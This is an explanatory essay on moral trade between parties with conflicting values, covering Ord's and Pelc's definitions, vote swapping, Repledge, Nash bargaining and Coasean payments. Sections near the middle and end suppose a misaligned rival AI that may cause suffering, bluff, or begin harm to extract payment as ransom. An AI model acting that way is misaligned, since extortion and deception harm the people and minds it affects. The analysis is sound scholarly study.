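# Moral trade between agents whose values conflict

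## What moral trade is

Moral trade is exchange between parties who disagree about what is right or valuable. Each gives up something that matters less by its own moral view and gets something that matters more, so both can think the deal makes the world better without either changing its mind. The idea and the name come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *Moral Trade* (2015) explains the idea through two invented cases.

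Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants less animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries, but he doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat most of the time because it is a bit more convenient. Each finds the other's priorities frustrating. So they make a deal: Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty, and Paul will become a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in once a year. By giving up meat, a small sacrifice for him, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to a cause he cares about. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not have given 1 percent for their sake alone, but she agrees because Paul's becoming a vegetarian roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

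Rebecca and Christopher, two colleagues, disagree more sharply. Congress is debating a gun control bill, and Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes it, while Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. An onlooker points out that together the two gifts would achieve nothing, and that both of them also like Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. Each would still rather give their own $1,000 to the gun campaign, but then the other's $1,000 would go to the opposing side. Given that, both prefer that the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam.

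Ord picked equal sums to keep the second case simple, but the trade can work even when the sums are quite unequal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the pair could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. The trade can also work if each thinks their own side gets twice as much done per dollar. Each would then value the two opposed $1,000 gifts together at about the same as $500 to their own side. Redirecting those gifts provides $2,000 for Oxfam, so the trade makes sense for anyone who thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's campaign.

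### Two definitions

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This excludes trades that the parties would make even if their moral views were the same. For example, the directors of two charities might swap a car for a website redesign. Both may think the swap makes the world better, and they may well have different moral views, but they would make the same swap if their views were identical, because their charities need different things.

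The definition covers two sorts of deal. In a pure moral trade, both parties see the result as morally better. Rebecca and Christopher's deal is the clearest example. Victoria and Paul's also fits, though each of them gives up a little money or convenience. In a mixed moral trade, only one party needs to see a moral gain. For example, Victoria could find someone who is half inclined to give up meat and pay them to do it. She would get a moral gain at a small cost, and the other person would get cash. Mixed trades are already familiar, since, as Ord points out, a donor to a charity with paid staff is in effect paying someone to do good that they would not otherwise have done.

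Economists count moral preferences as preferences, so for them moral trade is a kind of ordinary trade. Ord was struck that so little moral trade happens and that almost no markets exist to help people do it.

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft. He distinguishes moral convictions from tastes. If you like blueberries, you are better off when your neighbour likes raspberries, because you can swap and don't compete for the same fruit. Victoria, however, would be happiest if Paul already agreed with her about animals and no deal were necessary. Pelc's test for a moral trade is that each side cares how the other behaves and would prefer the other to share its beliefs, even though trade can narrow the gap between them.

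Pelc applies the test to two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that each can keep their holy days. The Jewish colleague works at Christmas and the Christian works on Shabbat. Both gain morally by their own standards. But neither is trying to change what the other does on any given day, and each is glad that they differ, because that makes the swap possible. Pelc concludes that this is conventional trade with some moral content.

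Ord's definition seems to give the opposite answer, because the colleagues can swap only if they hold different days sacred. Ord doesn't discuss this case, but he says that moral views can differ merely in whom they are about. His example is a theory that strictly forbids you to lie but requires nothing of you about other people's lies. Two people who hold it have different duties, and Ord thinks this could give them something to trade. Pelc writes that all of Ord's examples meet the narrower test. The two main cases do, but the lying example doesn't seem to.

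The narrower test also has difficulty with mixed trades. The person whom Victoria pays to give up meat may not care how she lives, so long as she pays. A similar problem arises in one of Pelc's own examples, the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay to keep the Brazilian rainforest standing. Like the blueberry eater, Brazil seems to profit from the other side's stronger feelings. Pelc replies in a footnote that Brazil may be weighing the forest against the relief of poverty, in which case it would prefer Norway to share its priorities and pay for both. That reply is plausible for a government with a moral cause of its own, but less plausible for a farmer who just wants the income.

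Ord's definition is more useful for deals in which the seller may have no moral views. Pelc's test, though, picks out deals in which each party thinks the other wants the wrong things. This disagreement is what makes the harder cases hard, and it is absent from the shift swap.

### What it is not

If Victoria had persuaded Paul that animals matter, he would have given up meat without getting anything in return and carried on after she stopped donating. Under the deal, his opinion of animals doesn't change, and he has reason to keep to his new diet only while she keeps donating. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, and suggests that someone who acts compassionately because of a trade might slowly become compassionate, though the trade doesn't depend on this.

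An alliance also differs from moral trade, because its members want the same thing and neither has to give anything up. A utilitarian and a Hindu, for example, might campaign together for vegetarianism, each for their own reasons. Ord likens this to the philosopher John Rawls's modus vivendi, an agreement that each side joins because it is useful. Rawls contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks cooperate "for the right reasons", on principles that all of them can endorse. Moral trade is far from an overlapping consensus, since Paul and Victoria share no principle about meat, and Rebecca and Christopher share none about guns. Each pair's bargain lasts only while it suits them both.

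Moral trade also resembles the way one person might hedge between moral theories. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter might eat less meat, giving some weight to each theory they find plausible. In both cases, the formal analysis starts by scoring every option by each moral view and discarding any option that another one beats on one view and at least matches on the rest. But as Ord notes, a trade, unlike one person's hedging, also has a default, which is what happens if the parties make no deal. Paul can always go back to eating meat, so he will refuse any arrangement that he thinks is worse than that.

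Ord describes one borderline case. Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about the climate, so he flies and pays to offset twice the flight's carbon emissions. This serves both his self-interest and his conscience better than staying at home. Ord calls it a kind of trade within one person, but leaves it outside the formal definition.

### Vote swapping

Politicians often make moral trades. In Ord's example, an independent senator who holds the balance of power backs several of the government's bills in return for one policy the senator feels strongly about. The best-known moral trade between ordinary citizens is the vote swap, which became popular in the United States in 2000.

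The 2000 presidential race between Al Gore and George W. Bush was extremely close, and Gore's supporters feared that votes for Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, would let Bush win swing states. A Nader supporter in a swing state who preferred Gore to Bush could swap votes with a Gore supporter in a state whose result was not in doubt. Gore would gain a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader's national total would stay the same, which mattered because his party needed 5 percent of the popular vote to qualify for federal funding. The trade depends on the voters' disagreement as well as their locations. If both had liked Nader best and dreaded Bush, the one in the safe state would have been voting for Nader anyway and would have had nothing to offer.

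Several websites matched such pairs. One, voteswap2000.com, opened on 26 October 2000 and paired 5,041 people. Four days later, California's Secretary of State, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution for brokering votes, and they shut down the matching system. The owners of a similar site, votexchange2000.com, shut down theirs when they heard of the threat. Matching sites returned for the 2004 election while the legal dispute continued.

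The case ended in 2007 in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Porter v. Bowen*, Judge Raymond Fisher (2007) wrote for the court that California's threat had violated the First Amendment. A vote buyer offers private profit, but a swapper can gain only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. California had a real interest in preventing fraud, since people could lie about where they lived, swap the same vote several times under different e-mail addresses, or promise a vote they didn't intend to cast. But the court found no evidence that anyone had done so, and held that California could not justify disabling the sites completely.

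The court could not say how many of the 5,041 had kept their word, because ballots are secret and nobody can check. The site told users that the swap was "just a friendly agreement" and that it was best to swap with someone they knew. What Ord calls factual trust is missing here: confidence that the other side is doing what it promised.

Vote swapping continues. In the British general election of July 2024, a site called Swap My Vote paired, for example, Labour supporters in safe seats with Greens in seats that Labour might lose to the Conservatives. Byline Times' *Tens of Thousands Expected to ‘Vote Swap’* (2024) gave a forecast of tens of thousands, but the site's founder, Tom de Grunwald, reported "thousands of people involved".

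In the American presidential election that November, a group called Swap Your Vote offered better terms to voters who were angry about the war in Gaza. Each vote for Kamala Harris in a swing state was matched with two protest votes in safe states. The group's organiser, Rae Abileah, explained in The Intercept's *Swing-State Voters Disillusioned With Kamala Harris* (2024) that the doubling was meant to acknowledge how much the campaign was asking of those voters. Bose and Afreen (2024), writing for the news site Votebeat, put the number of people matched at around 15,000. Donald Trump still won every swing state, and the Greens again fell short of 5 percent. For the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the campaign site Vote to Survive! (2026) invited people to swap votes in House and Senate races but gave no figure for how many had signed up.

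The legality of vote swapping is a little less settled than Ord suggested in 2015, when he wrote that it had been "officially declared to be legal". The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and election lawyers told Bose and Afreen that another court could still treat a swap as a form of vote buying.

These vote swaps are limited evidence about moral trade because the swappers had similar politics. Gore and Nader supporters who swapped both put Bush last, and de Grunwald said that almost all of his users were progressives. The swappers disagreed about their first choice but agreed about whom to stop, which makes them much easier to bring together than Rebecca and Christopher.

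### Repledge

Repledge, founded by the tax law professor Eric Zolt, tried to bring real opponents together by turning the gun control deal into a market. *AO 2015-08* (2015), a summary by the Federal Election Commission, which regulates American campaign money, explains how it would have worked. Supporters of the two main presidential candidates pledge money, and each names a charity as an alternative. If they pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, the site sends $700 from each side, $1,400 in total, to the charities. The first candidate gets the remaining $300, and the second gets nothing.

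This design solves much of the trust problem that vote swapping can't. Repledge would have placed a hold on each donor's credit card and moved the money itself once a fund drive closed, so no donor would have had to rely on an opponent's word. But it could not have shown what donors would otherwise have done with their money, so they would still have needed what Ord calls counterfactual trust.

Repledge asked the Commission for an opinion twice, and the Commission approved the platform the second time. On 10 May 2012, according to the FEC's *In the Matter of Repledge* (2012), the commissioners voted on two competing drafts and tied 3–3 on each. An opinion needs four votes, so the request lapsed. Repledge asked again in 2015. Two more drafts failed on 29 October, one of them by another 3–3 tie, according to the FEC's *In the Matter of Repledge* (2015). On 9 November, as a second certificate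 from the FEC shows, the commissioners approved a new draft by 4–2. Ord's paper appeared in the October 2015 issue of its journal, just too early to include the approval, so it reports that the Commission split 3–3 and could give no clear advice. Pelc reports that the Commission eventually approved the platform.

Approval did not lead to any trades. Ord says that the 2012 site came down before anyone could trade on it, and Pelc says that the platform never ran because it lacked money. Zolt had estimated the cost at about $2 million, mostly for processing card payments. Pelc has since found in surveys that most Americans say they would accept a deal of this kind. No one has tested at any significant scale whether they would do it with their own money, against people they really oppose.

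### When the other party is an AI

The two colleagues could instead be two very powerful AI systems. One, the aligned AI, pursues what humans value. The other, the rival, has goals that conflict with those values, most likely because its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. Both control resources, and neither can overrule the other.

Much of what the rival does with its share may be worthless by human standards but harmless, such as covering a planet with useless machinery. But its projects might also involve vast numbers of minds that suffer, either because it wants them to or because it doesn't care. The aligned AI would consider the machinery only a waste, but it would consider the suffering disvalue, which is anything an agent counts as positively bad rather than merely worthless.

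The aligned AI might then make an offer like Victoria's, giving the rival some resources if it pursues its goals in a way that causes no suffering. This is a moral trade by Ord's definition even if the rival's goals don't amount to a moral view. In that case it is a mixed one, like Victoria's payment to a stranger who just wants the money. It also meets Pelc's test, since each AI would be better off by its own standards if the other shared its goals.

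But Victoria and Paul were friends, and Paul was eating meat long before she offered him anything. An aligned AI may not know what its rival would have done without the offer. The rival might have planned the suffering all along, or begun it to get something for stopping, in which case the deal looks more like ransom. It might also be bluffing. Ord raises the worry that someone who sees nothing wrong with meat could start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and a rival AI could have far more to gain from the same trick. Even if the aligned AI could rule out these possibilities, it would still have to work out how much the rival's restraint is worth, and whether some bargains with such an agent are wrong whatever the terms.

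## Where the gains come from and when there are none

Whether two parties have anything to trade depends on what would happen without a deal and on what else they could do. Ord plots these options on a graph, where each point stands for something the pair could do, separately or together. A point's height shows how good the option is by the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how good it is by the second party's. The points cluster around a rising line if the two views largely agree and around a falling line if they largely conflict.

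One point is the default. Every option above and to the right of it is better by both views, so any deal has to come from that region. For Rebecca and Christopher, the joint gift to Oxfam is one of these options.

A move into that region is a Pareto improvement, a change that at least one party considers better and neither considers worse. An option is Pareto optimal if no further Pareto improvement is possible. There may be several Pareto optimal deals, and the parties will disagree about which is best, since the first party wants the highest point and the second wants the one furthest to the right. Ord calls a deal's distance above the default the first party's "moral surplus" and its distance to the right the second party's. If the parties negotiate badly, they can lose much of both surpluses. The two surpluses have no common unit, so the graph can't show which party has gained more.

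### Deals that need a lottery or a payment

Sometimes no option seems better for both parties than the default. In Ord's example, two people each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve much more as a team, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable, and so sees joining it as slightly worse than working alone.

Suppose one person wants to clean up a stream and another wants to paint a night shelter, and each scores an afternoon of working alone at 10. If both work on the stream, the first person scores the afternoon at 18 and the second scores it at 8. If both paint the shelter, the scores are reversed. Either plan leaves one of them worse off than working alone.

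If they expect many such Sundays, they can take turns and average 13 each. If there is only one, they can toss a coin, which also gives each an expected value of 13. Any lottery that gives the stream more than a 20 percent chance and less than an 80 percent chance is better for both than working alone.

They could also settle the matter with a payment. Ord suggests redirecting charitable donations, so that the deal remains a pure moral trade. Suppose that moving $100 from the stream champion's favourite charity to the painter's takes 1 point from the champion and gives the painter 2. If they clean the stream together and the champion redirects $200, the champion ends up with 16 points and the painter with 12. A lottery that gave the painter 12 would leave the champion with only 14.

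In Ord's diagram, too, the payment does better than the lottery, and he expects this to hold unless the value of each extra dollar changes sharply as the payment grows. The payment does better because it can go in either direction. If the redirected money had mattered more to the stream's champion than to the painter, the champion could have painted the shelter and the painter could have paid.

Brian Tomasik notes in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that people often become less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred when offered money for it. They seem more willing to compromise if the other side gives up something sacred in return.

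### Stars and planets

Tomasik imagines a contest between agents who want to fill space with happy simulated minds and agents who want only paperclips. The first group needs stars for energy, and the second needs planets for the iron and carbon in steel. Each group could trade away some of what it needs less.

In a simple example, there are 100 stars and 100 planets, and two agents, A and B, start with half of each. A values a star at 3 and a planet at 1, while B values a star at 1 and a planet at 3. A's 50 stars and 50 planets are worth 150 + 50 = 200 to A, and B's share is also worth 200 to B. If A trades all its planets for all B's stars, A has 100 stars and B has 100 planets, and each agent's holdings are now worth 300 to it.

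The whole gain comes from the difference in how many planets A and B would trade for a star. A would give up to three, and B would accept as little as a third of one. These limits are their reservation prices, and any rate between them, such as one for one, benefits both. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from a research group that studies how the long-term future could go well, suggests measuring such gains by the extra resources each party would have needed to do as well without trading. A would have needed 75 stars and 75 planets, 50% more than it had.

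The full swap isn't the only deal that both would prefer to the default. A could hold out for all the stars and 10 of the planets, which would give A 310 and B 270. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing among such deals. He laid down a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
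- If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- The units in which each party scores its own outcomes make no difference.

Nash proved that only one solution, now called the Nash bargaining solution, meets all of these conditions. It is the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the default.

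The full swap gives A and B gains of 100 each, so the product of their gains is 10,000. To get more than 300, A would have to keep some planets, each worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If A keeps *t* planets, the product is (100 + *t*)(100 − 3*t*) = 10,000 − 200*t* − 3*t*², which is less than 10,000 whenever *t* is above zero. The same holds if B keeps stars, so the full swap is the Nash solution. In a case this symmetrical, a rule that equalised the gains or maximised their sum would pick the same deal.

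The gains can also be unequal. In Nash's example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's score by 12 and Jack's by 5. Each man's scale is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that Bill benefited more than Jack.

The result also depends heavily on the default. If A had started with 70 stars and 70 planets, and B with 30 of each, the default scores would have been 280 and 120. The Nash solution would then give A all the stars and 20 of the planets, for scores of 320 and 240. A party can get better terms by improving its own default or worsening the other's, which makes threats tempting.

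In his first model, Nash considered only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He also assumed that each knows the other's preferences fully. A and B meet the consent condition only if A thinks B's paperclips are worthless and harmless. If B's factories caused suffering, B could lower A's score without A's consent.

The gains disappear if A and B value the same things for incompatible uses. Suppose both value a star at 3 and a planet at 1, and neither a star nor a planet can be used for both happy minds and paperclip factories. Each agent still starts at 200, but the two scores now always add up to 400, so one can gain only if the other loses. Swapping three planets for a star leaves both scores unchanged. The default is already Pareto optimal, and the Nash solution is to stay there.

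### Fighting or settling

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to remove most of that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The two movements are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the winner will be able to impose its values. Each side scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 to each.

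They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Some members of every species would remain, and robots or simulations that don't suffer could replace others. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as winning, so each side would get 60 for certain.

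On Ord's graph, fighting is a lottery between two victories, so its value lies on the straight line joining them. The compromise lies beyond that line because both sides have diminishing returns. Each cares a lot about its first few demands and less about the rest, so each loses little by giving up its last demands.

The stronger side still ends up with more under a compromise. Tomasik considers a case where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning a fight, and the possible compromises lie on a curve where their score is 100 minus the square of the welfarists' score divided by 100. The Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with expected scores of 80 and 20 from fighting. Tomasik accepts that this is a form of "might makes right" and sees no way around it.

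People fight a lot, even though settling would seem to be better for both sides. Tomasik suggests that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 70 from fighting and will turn down the deal worth 60. Either side may also have an incentive to mislead the other about its strength.

Some agents would rather gamble than compromise, even when both sides agree on the odds. Tomasik describes one who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If all the matter in reach is *M*, a guaranteed half is worth (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4. An even chance of the whole is worth *M*²/2, which is twice as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Two of them could still gain by agreeing to toss a coin for everything, because they would avoid whatever damage a war would do.

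If the value an agent gets rises in direct proportion to its resources, it is indifferent between a guaranteed half of the resources and an even chance of getting them all. Tomasik admits in a footnote that two such agents with mutually exclusive aims, one wanting only paperclips and the other only staples, gain nothing from splitting resources in proportion to their chances of winning. They might still avoid the losses from fighting, and they could gain by swapping materials if they needed different ones.

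The case for compromise is strongest when agents want very little. A person who wants only one immortal copy of herself cares almost entirely about the probability of getting it. A small guaranteed share could be worth far more to her than a tiny chance of controlling everything. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which is worth selling to cautious people even though the insurer doesn't mind the risk.

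### Cheap values and hybrid goods

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks how much good this kind of trade could do in a technologically advanced future. Some reasons for trade should remain, since groups may want different kinds of star system, care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, want their resources sooner, or be more willing to take risks. Disagreements about what will happen, which now often lead investors to trade, may become less common with superintelligent advice.

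Values that take few resources to satisfy leave the most room for a deal. The essay compares them to the hobby of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait and could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Or suppose most people have common-sense ideas of a good life, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, and each group would get almost everything it wanted.

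Even groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them. The essay calls two views resource-compatible if a single use of the resources, a "hybrid good", can almost fully satisfy both. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Separately, each might create beings that the other thought mostly worthless, but together they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

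Hybrid goods can produce gains even when A and B both value stars at 3 and planets at 1. If some use of all 100 stars and 100 planets gave each of them 90 percent of what it would get by owning everything, each would score 360 instead of 200.

A hybrid good can also affect the terms of a deal. Tomasik imagines that staples can contain paperclips, but not the reverse. A staple maximiser wouldn't normally include the paperclips, but it could offer to do so in return for a larger share of the resources, and both sides might gain.

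Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade between views that are linear and don't discount. On such a view, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, however far away they are or long they take to arrive. That rules out most of the easy deals, because neither side ever has enough and neither would accept fewer resources in return for getting them sooner or closer to home. A hybrid good could still help, but the best use of matter is probably very specific on each view, and a compromise between two such uses may be worth little on either.

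Agents whose values seem similar can have less to gain from trade. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods. Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because she and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods.

Two linear views can also gain only a limited amount from a hybrid good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even if both sides got 99.999 percent of the possible value from all the resources, each would only double what it got from its own half. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

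The 2026 paper describes how trade among many parties can exceed this ceiling. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value slightly, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values their own simulations a thousand times as much as an equal amount of the shared good. If everyone switches to the shared good, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, a thousandfold gain by their own values.

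The same deal is much harder to justify with two parties. Each gives up its own half and gets two halves of the shared good, so each half of the shared good must be worth more than half as much to it as the half it gave up. Large groups have a different problem, because each member would most like the others to switch while it carries on as before. Forethought thinks taxation may be the best remedy. The deal also requires people to share some goals, and they don't need it if they share all of them.

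It is unclear how common linear views will be. Forethought suggests that they could become more common as people get richer, because people who have satisfied their modest wants will spend the rest of their money on whatever they always want more of. If so, the timing of a bargain matters, because someone who would settle today for a comfortable life might later want as many galaxies as possible.

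### Opposite preferences

The limit of doubling applies when each side thinks the other's use of resources is worthless. If one side thinks the other's use is bad, stopping that use can be worth much more. For example, Rebecca's deal with Christopher takes her from no net gain to $2,000 for Oxfam. Paying an agent to stop causing suffering could produce large gains for the same reason.

Rebecca and Christopher can trade because they both value Oxfam. If they disagreed about everything as completely as they do about guns, they would have nothing to trade.

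Tomasik represents an agent's values as a list of weights, for instance on happiness, knowledge and paperclips, with negative weights for things the agent dislikes. The agent scores a change by multiplying each part of it by the corresponding weight and adding up the results. If Christopher's weights were the same as Rebecca's with every sign reversed, he would score any change at −5 that she scored at +5. On Ord's graph, all the options would lie on a falling line through the default, so none could be above and to the right of it, where both agents gain.

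Lotteries wouldn't help, because a mixture of points on a straight line is still on the line. Side payments wouldn't help either, because Christopher would dislike giving something up just as much as Rebecca would like receiving it. They wouldn't even share an interest in avoiding a destructive fight, since he would benefit if it was bad for her.

Unless the two agents' lists of weights are exact opposites, up to a change of scale, some imaginable change would please both, though the real world may not offer it. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and doesn't care who suffers is far from the exact opposite of an AI that cares about suffering, because it would be just as happy with paperclips made without hurting anyone.

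### Gains the parties have yet to discover

Two parties may also seem more opposed than they are because they have thought about their options too crudely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. While they think only about how to divide it, one's gain is the other's loss. Then they learn that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

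London and Mohseni use the term "value refinement" for when an agent splits a broad option, such as dividing the orange, into narrower ones and works out how much it values each. They assume that the agent's present score for the broad option equals the average score it expects to give that option after thinking harder, and that the agent thinks the narrower options might differ in value. An option worth 10 might turn out to include one worth 8 and another worth 12, and the agent could then choose the better one. So if thinking takes no time or other resources, an agent deciding alone should expect to gain from it.

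The paper extends this to games in which one player's winnings are always the other's losses. Each of two players has two possible moves, and one player refines one of them into two versions. By the theorem, the expected sum of their payoffs then rises above zero if they reach the best available equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon alone. The sum rises because both players will sometimes prefer the same version of the refined move and can drop the other, so they keep the outcomes that are better than expected and avoid some of those that are worse.

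The theorem requires only that the changes in the two players' payoffs might not exactly cancel. But the proof in the appendix makes a stronger assumption, which is the one most open to doubt in a bitter conflict, that the changes don't tend to go in opposite directions. The result is also about the sum of the payoffs, so one player could still lose. And it fails if both players are sure that the game will stay zero-sum after refinement, as they would be in chess or poker.

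A second theorem concerns Nash bargaining. Two parties in symmetrical positions are dividing a single resource when they learn that it has two parts, like the seeds and rind of the orange. If each part has diminishing returns, the values of the parts add up, and the parties might weight the parts differently, then both parties can expect a better result than before. A corollary is that the expected gains grow as the parties' preferences become less alike.

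The stars and planets example shows the same pattern. If A and B both value stars and planets at 2 each, each agent starts at 200 and trade can't improve on that. If A values stars at 3 and planets at 1, and B does the reverse, trade takes each of them from 200 to 300. If A values only stars, at 4 each, and B values only planets, also at 4 each, both go from 200 to 400.

However, the proof of the bargaining theorem has a gap. It relies on the claim that adding new deals while keeping the default the same never makes either party worse off under the Nash solution. This isn't true in general. Suppose the default is worth zero to both parties, and the possible deals are worth 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 and 75, along with any lottery among them. The Nash solution is 75 each. Now add a deal worth 100 to the first party and 70 to the second. The product of the parties' gains is 7,000, compared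 with 5,625 for the old deal, so the new deal becomes the solution and the second party loses 5.

The theorem's conclusion might still hold under its other assumptions, but this step doesn't establish it. London and Mohseni separately show that whenever the parties weight the two parts differently, some division is better for both than splitting each part evenly. So the parties have something to trade, but this result doesn't show that Nash bargaining will always share the benefit between them.

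Both results also assume that refinement takes almost no resources and that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. London and Mohseni say that the gains may shrink without common knowledge, and if thinking takes significant resources, an agent should stop once the next round would use up more than it is likely to gain. An aligned AI might have a lot to learn from refinement, because human values are vague and people haven't considered most of the things that a galaxy could contain. A rival that already knew exactly how many paperclips it could get from each star and planet would have nothing left to refine.

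## Paying a rival to stop producing disvalue

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that restraining a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors also harms the factory's owner. We should therefore ask which harm is worse, rather than the usual question of how to restrain the factory. He also showed that the neighbors can pay the owner to stop.

In Coase's main example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year, and three destroy 6. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3 a year. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three. Keeping the third steer would then mean giving up $3, which reduces his profits as much as paying $3 in damages. Either way, he'll keep it only if it earns him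 at least $3 on top of its other costs, so the herd is the same size under both rules.

Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing. The total payment depends on how many cattle the farmer expects without a deal, since he'll pay more if he expects four than if he expects three. Coase admits that the cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to raise the payment, but he treats this as a manoeuvre before the bargain, with no effect on the final number of cattle.

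Tomasik applies the argument to computer programs that suffer. Many factions might want to run learning programs with "suffering subroutines", parts that suffer as a by-product of the learning. People who want to reduce suffering would see these much like pollution. They could give up their chance of controlling some stars and planets in exchange for the other factions using painless algorithms that need slightly more resources.

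There may be no law that says whether a powerful AI may run such programs. If the rival can run them and nobody can easily stop it, the aligned AI is like a farmer whose neighbour isn't liable for damage.

### The range of prices

Suppose a rival AI makes paperclips with a process that causes suffering. To prevent the suffering, the aligned AI would give up 1,000 units of a resource that both AIs use. The rival doesn't care about the suffering, but a painless method would use 200 more units. Assume the two have already made any swaps like stars for planets, so an extra unit is worth the same to each.

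Any price from 200 to 1,000 suits both, though at either end one of them only breaks even. At 300, the rival gains 100 and the aligned AI gains 700. The Nash solution is 600, which gives each a gain of 400, but the actual price would depend on how well they bargain and how much each knows about the other's limit.

Now suppose the rival wants the suffering itself and values it at 1,200. It will refuse anything less than 1,200, and the aligned AI won't pay more than 1,000, so no price is acceptable to both.

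The aligned AI and its rival might still agree on a partial reduction. Suppose the suffering comes in ten equal batches, and the aligned AI would pay 100 to prevent each one. The rival values the first batch at 210, the second at 190, and so on down to 30 for the tenth, for a total of 1,200. The last four batches are worth only 240 to the rival, while the aligned AI would pay up to 400 to prevent them. A price between 240 and 400 would stop those four batches, and the other six would go ahead.

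Tomasik describes a similar compromise over a robotics company that trains its robots with a very effective but painful algorithm. Robot welfarists want to ban the algorithm completely. After a long fight in the legislature, the company keeps the right to use it, but only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Most of the suffering stops, and the company can still use the algorithm where it matters most to it.

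### What the rival does with the payment

An aligned AI that pays a rival to stop causing suffering has to care how the rival spends the payment, because the rival may spend it on something else that causes suffering. Coase's farmer has no reason to care how the cattle-raiser spends the $3 he receives.

Suppose a share *f* of the payment *P* funds new harm, and each unit spent this way causes harm that the aligned AI values at *k*. The aligned AI loses the payment itself, *P*, and also suffers new harm worth *fkP*. So the deal is worth it only if

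1,000 > *P*(1 + *fk*).

If half of the payment leaks (*f* = 0.5) and each leaked unit does 2 units of harm (*k* = 2), a payment of 300 costs the aligned AI 600 in total. It still gains 400, and it could pay up to 500 without losing. But if the whole payment leaks (*f* = 1) and each unit does 4 units of harm (*k* = 4), the same payment costs it 1,500 and leaves it 500 worse off than no deal. It could then pay at most 200 without losing. The rival needs at least that much to cover its own costs, so no price leaves both of them better off.

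The size of the leak depends partly on what the rival's extra cost of 200 consists of. If the painless method uses 200 more units of energy, the rival has only 100 left over from a payment of 300, so *f* can't be more than a third. Even with *k* = 4, the aligned AI loses at most 700 from the deal. But if the painless method is just slower, and the 200 measures how much the rival minds the delay, the rival can spend the whole payment on new harm.

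The aligned AI could demand that the rival use painless methods for everything. If the rival complied, its new projects wouldn't cause suffering either, but it would ask for more because those projects would also take more resources. Alternatively, the aligned AI could pay in finished paperclips instead of energy. A rival that only wants paperclips would lose little by this. But the payment would free some of the matter and energy the rival had meant to use for making paperclips, so the aligned AI would still have to monitor how the rival used its other resources.

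### Keeping what the rival values

The cheapest deals remove the suffering and leave almost everything else as it was. Coase describes a similar deal in a footnote, where a cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage his cattle do to a farmer's crop. The farmer earns $2 from the crop, and the cattle do $3 of damage to it. A hardier crop would earn him $1, and the cattle would do $1 of damage. Switching loses the farmer $1 and saves the cattle-raiser $2, so both gain if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $1 and $2 to switch. Coase concludes that a bargain is possible whenever changing the crop reduces the damage by more than it reduces the crop's value.

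A much harder case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die in agony, and they regard this as right. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced than the humans, can't bear suffering in anyone.

In an earlier instalment, *The Super Happy People*, the humans say they couldn't accept either leaving the Babyeaters alone or exterminating them. They wanted to save the children but didn't know what to do once those children grew up and wanted to eat children of their own.

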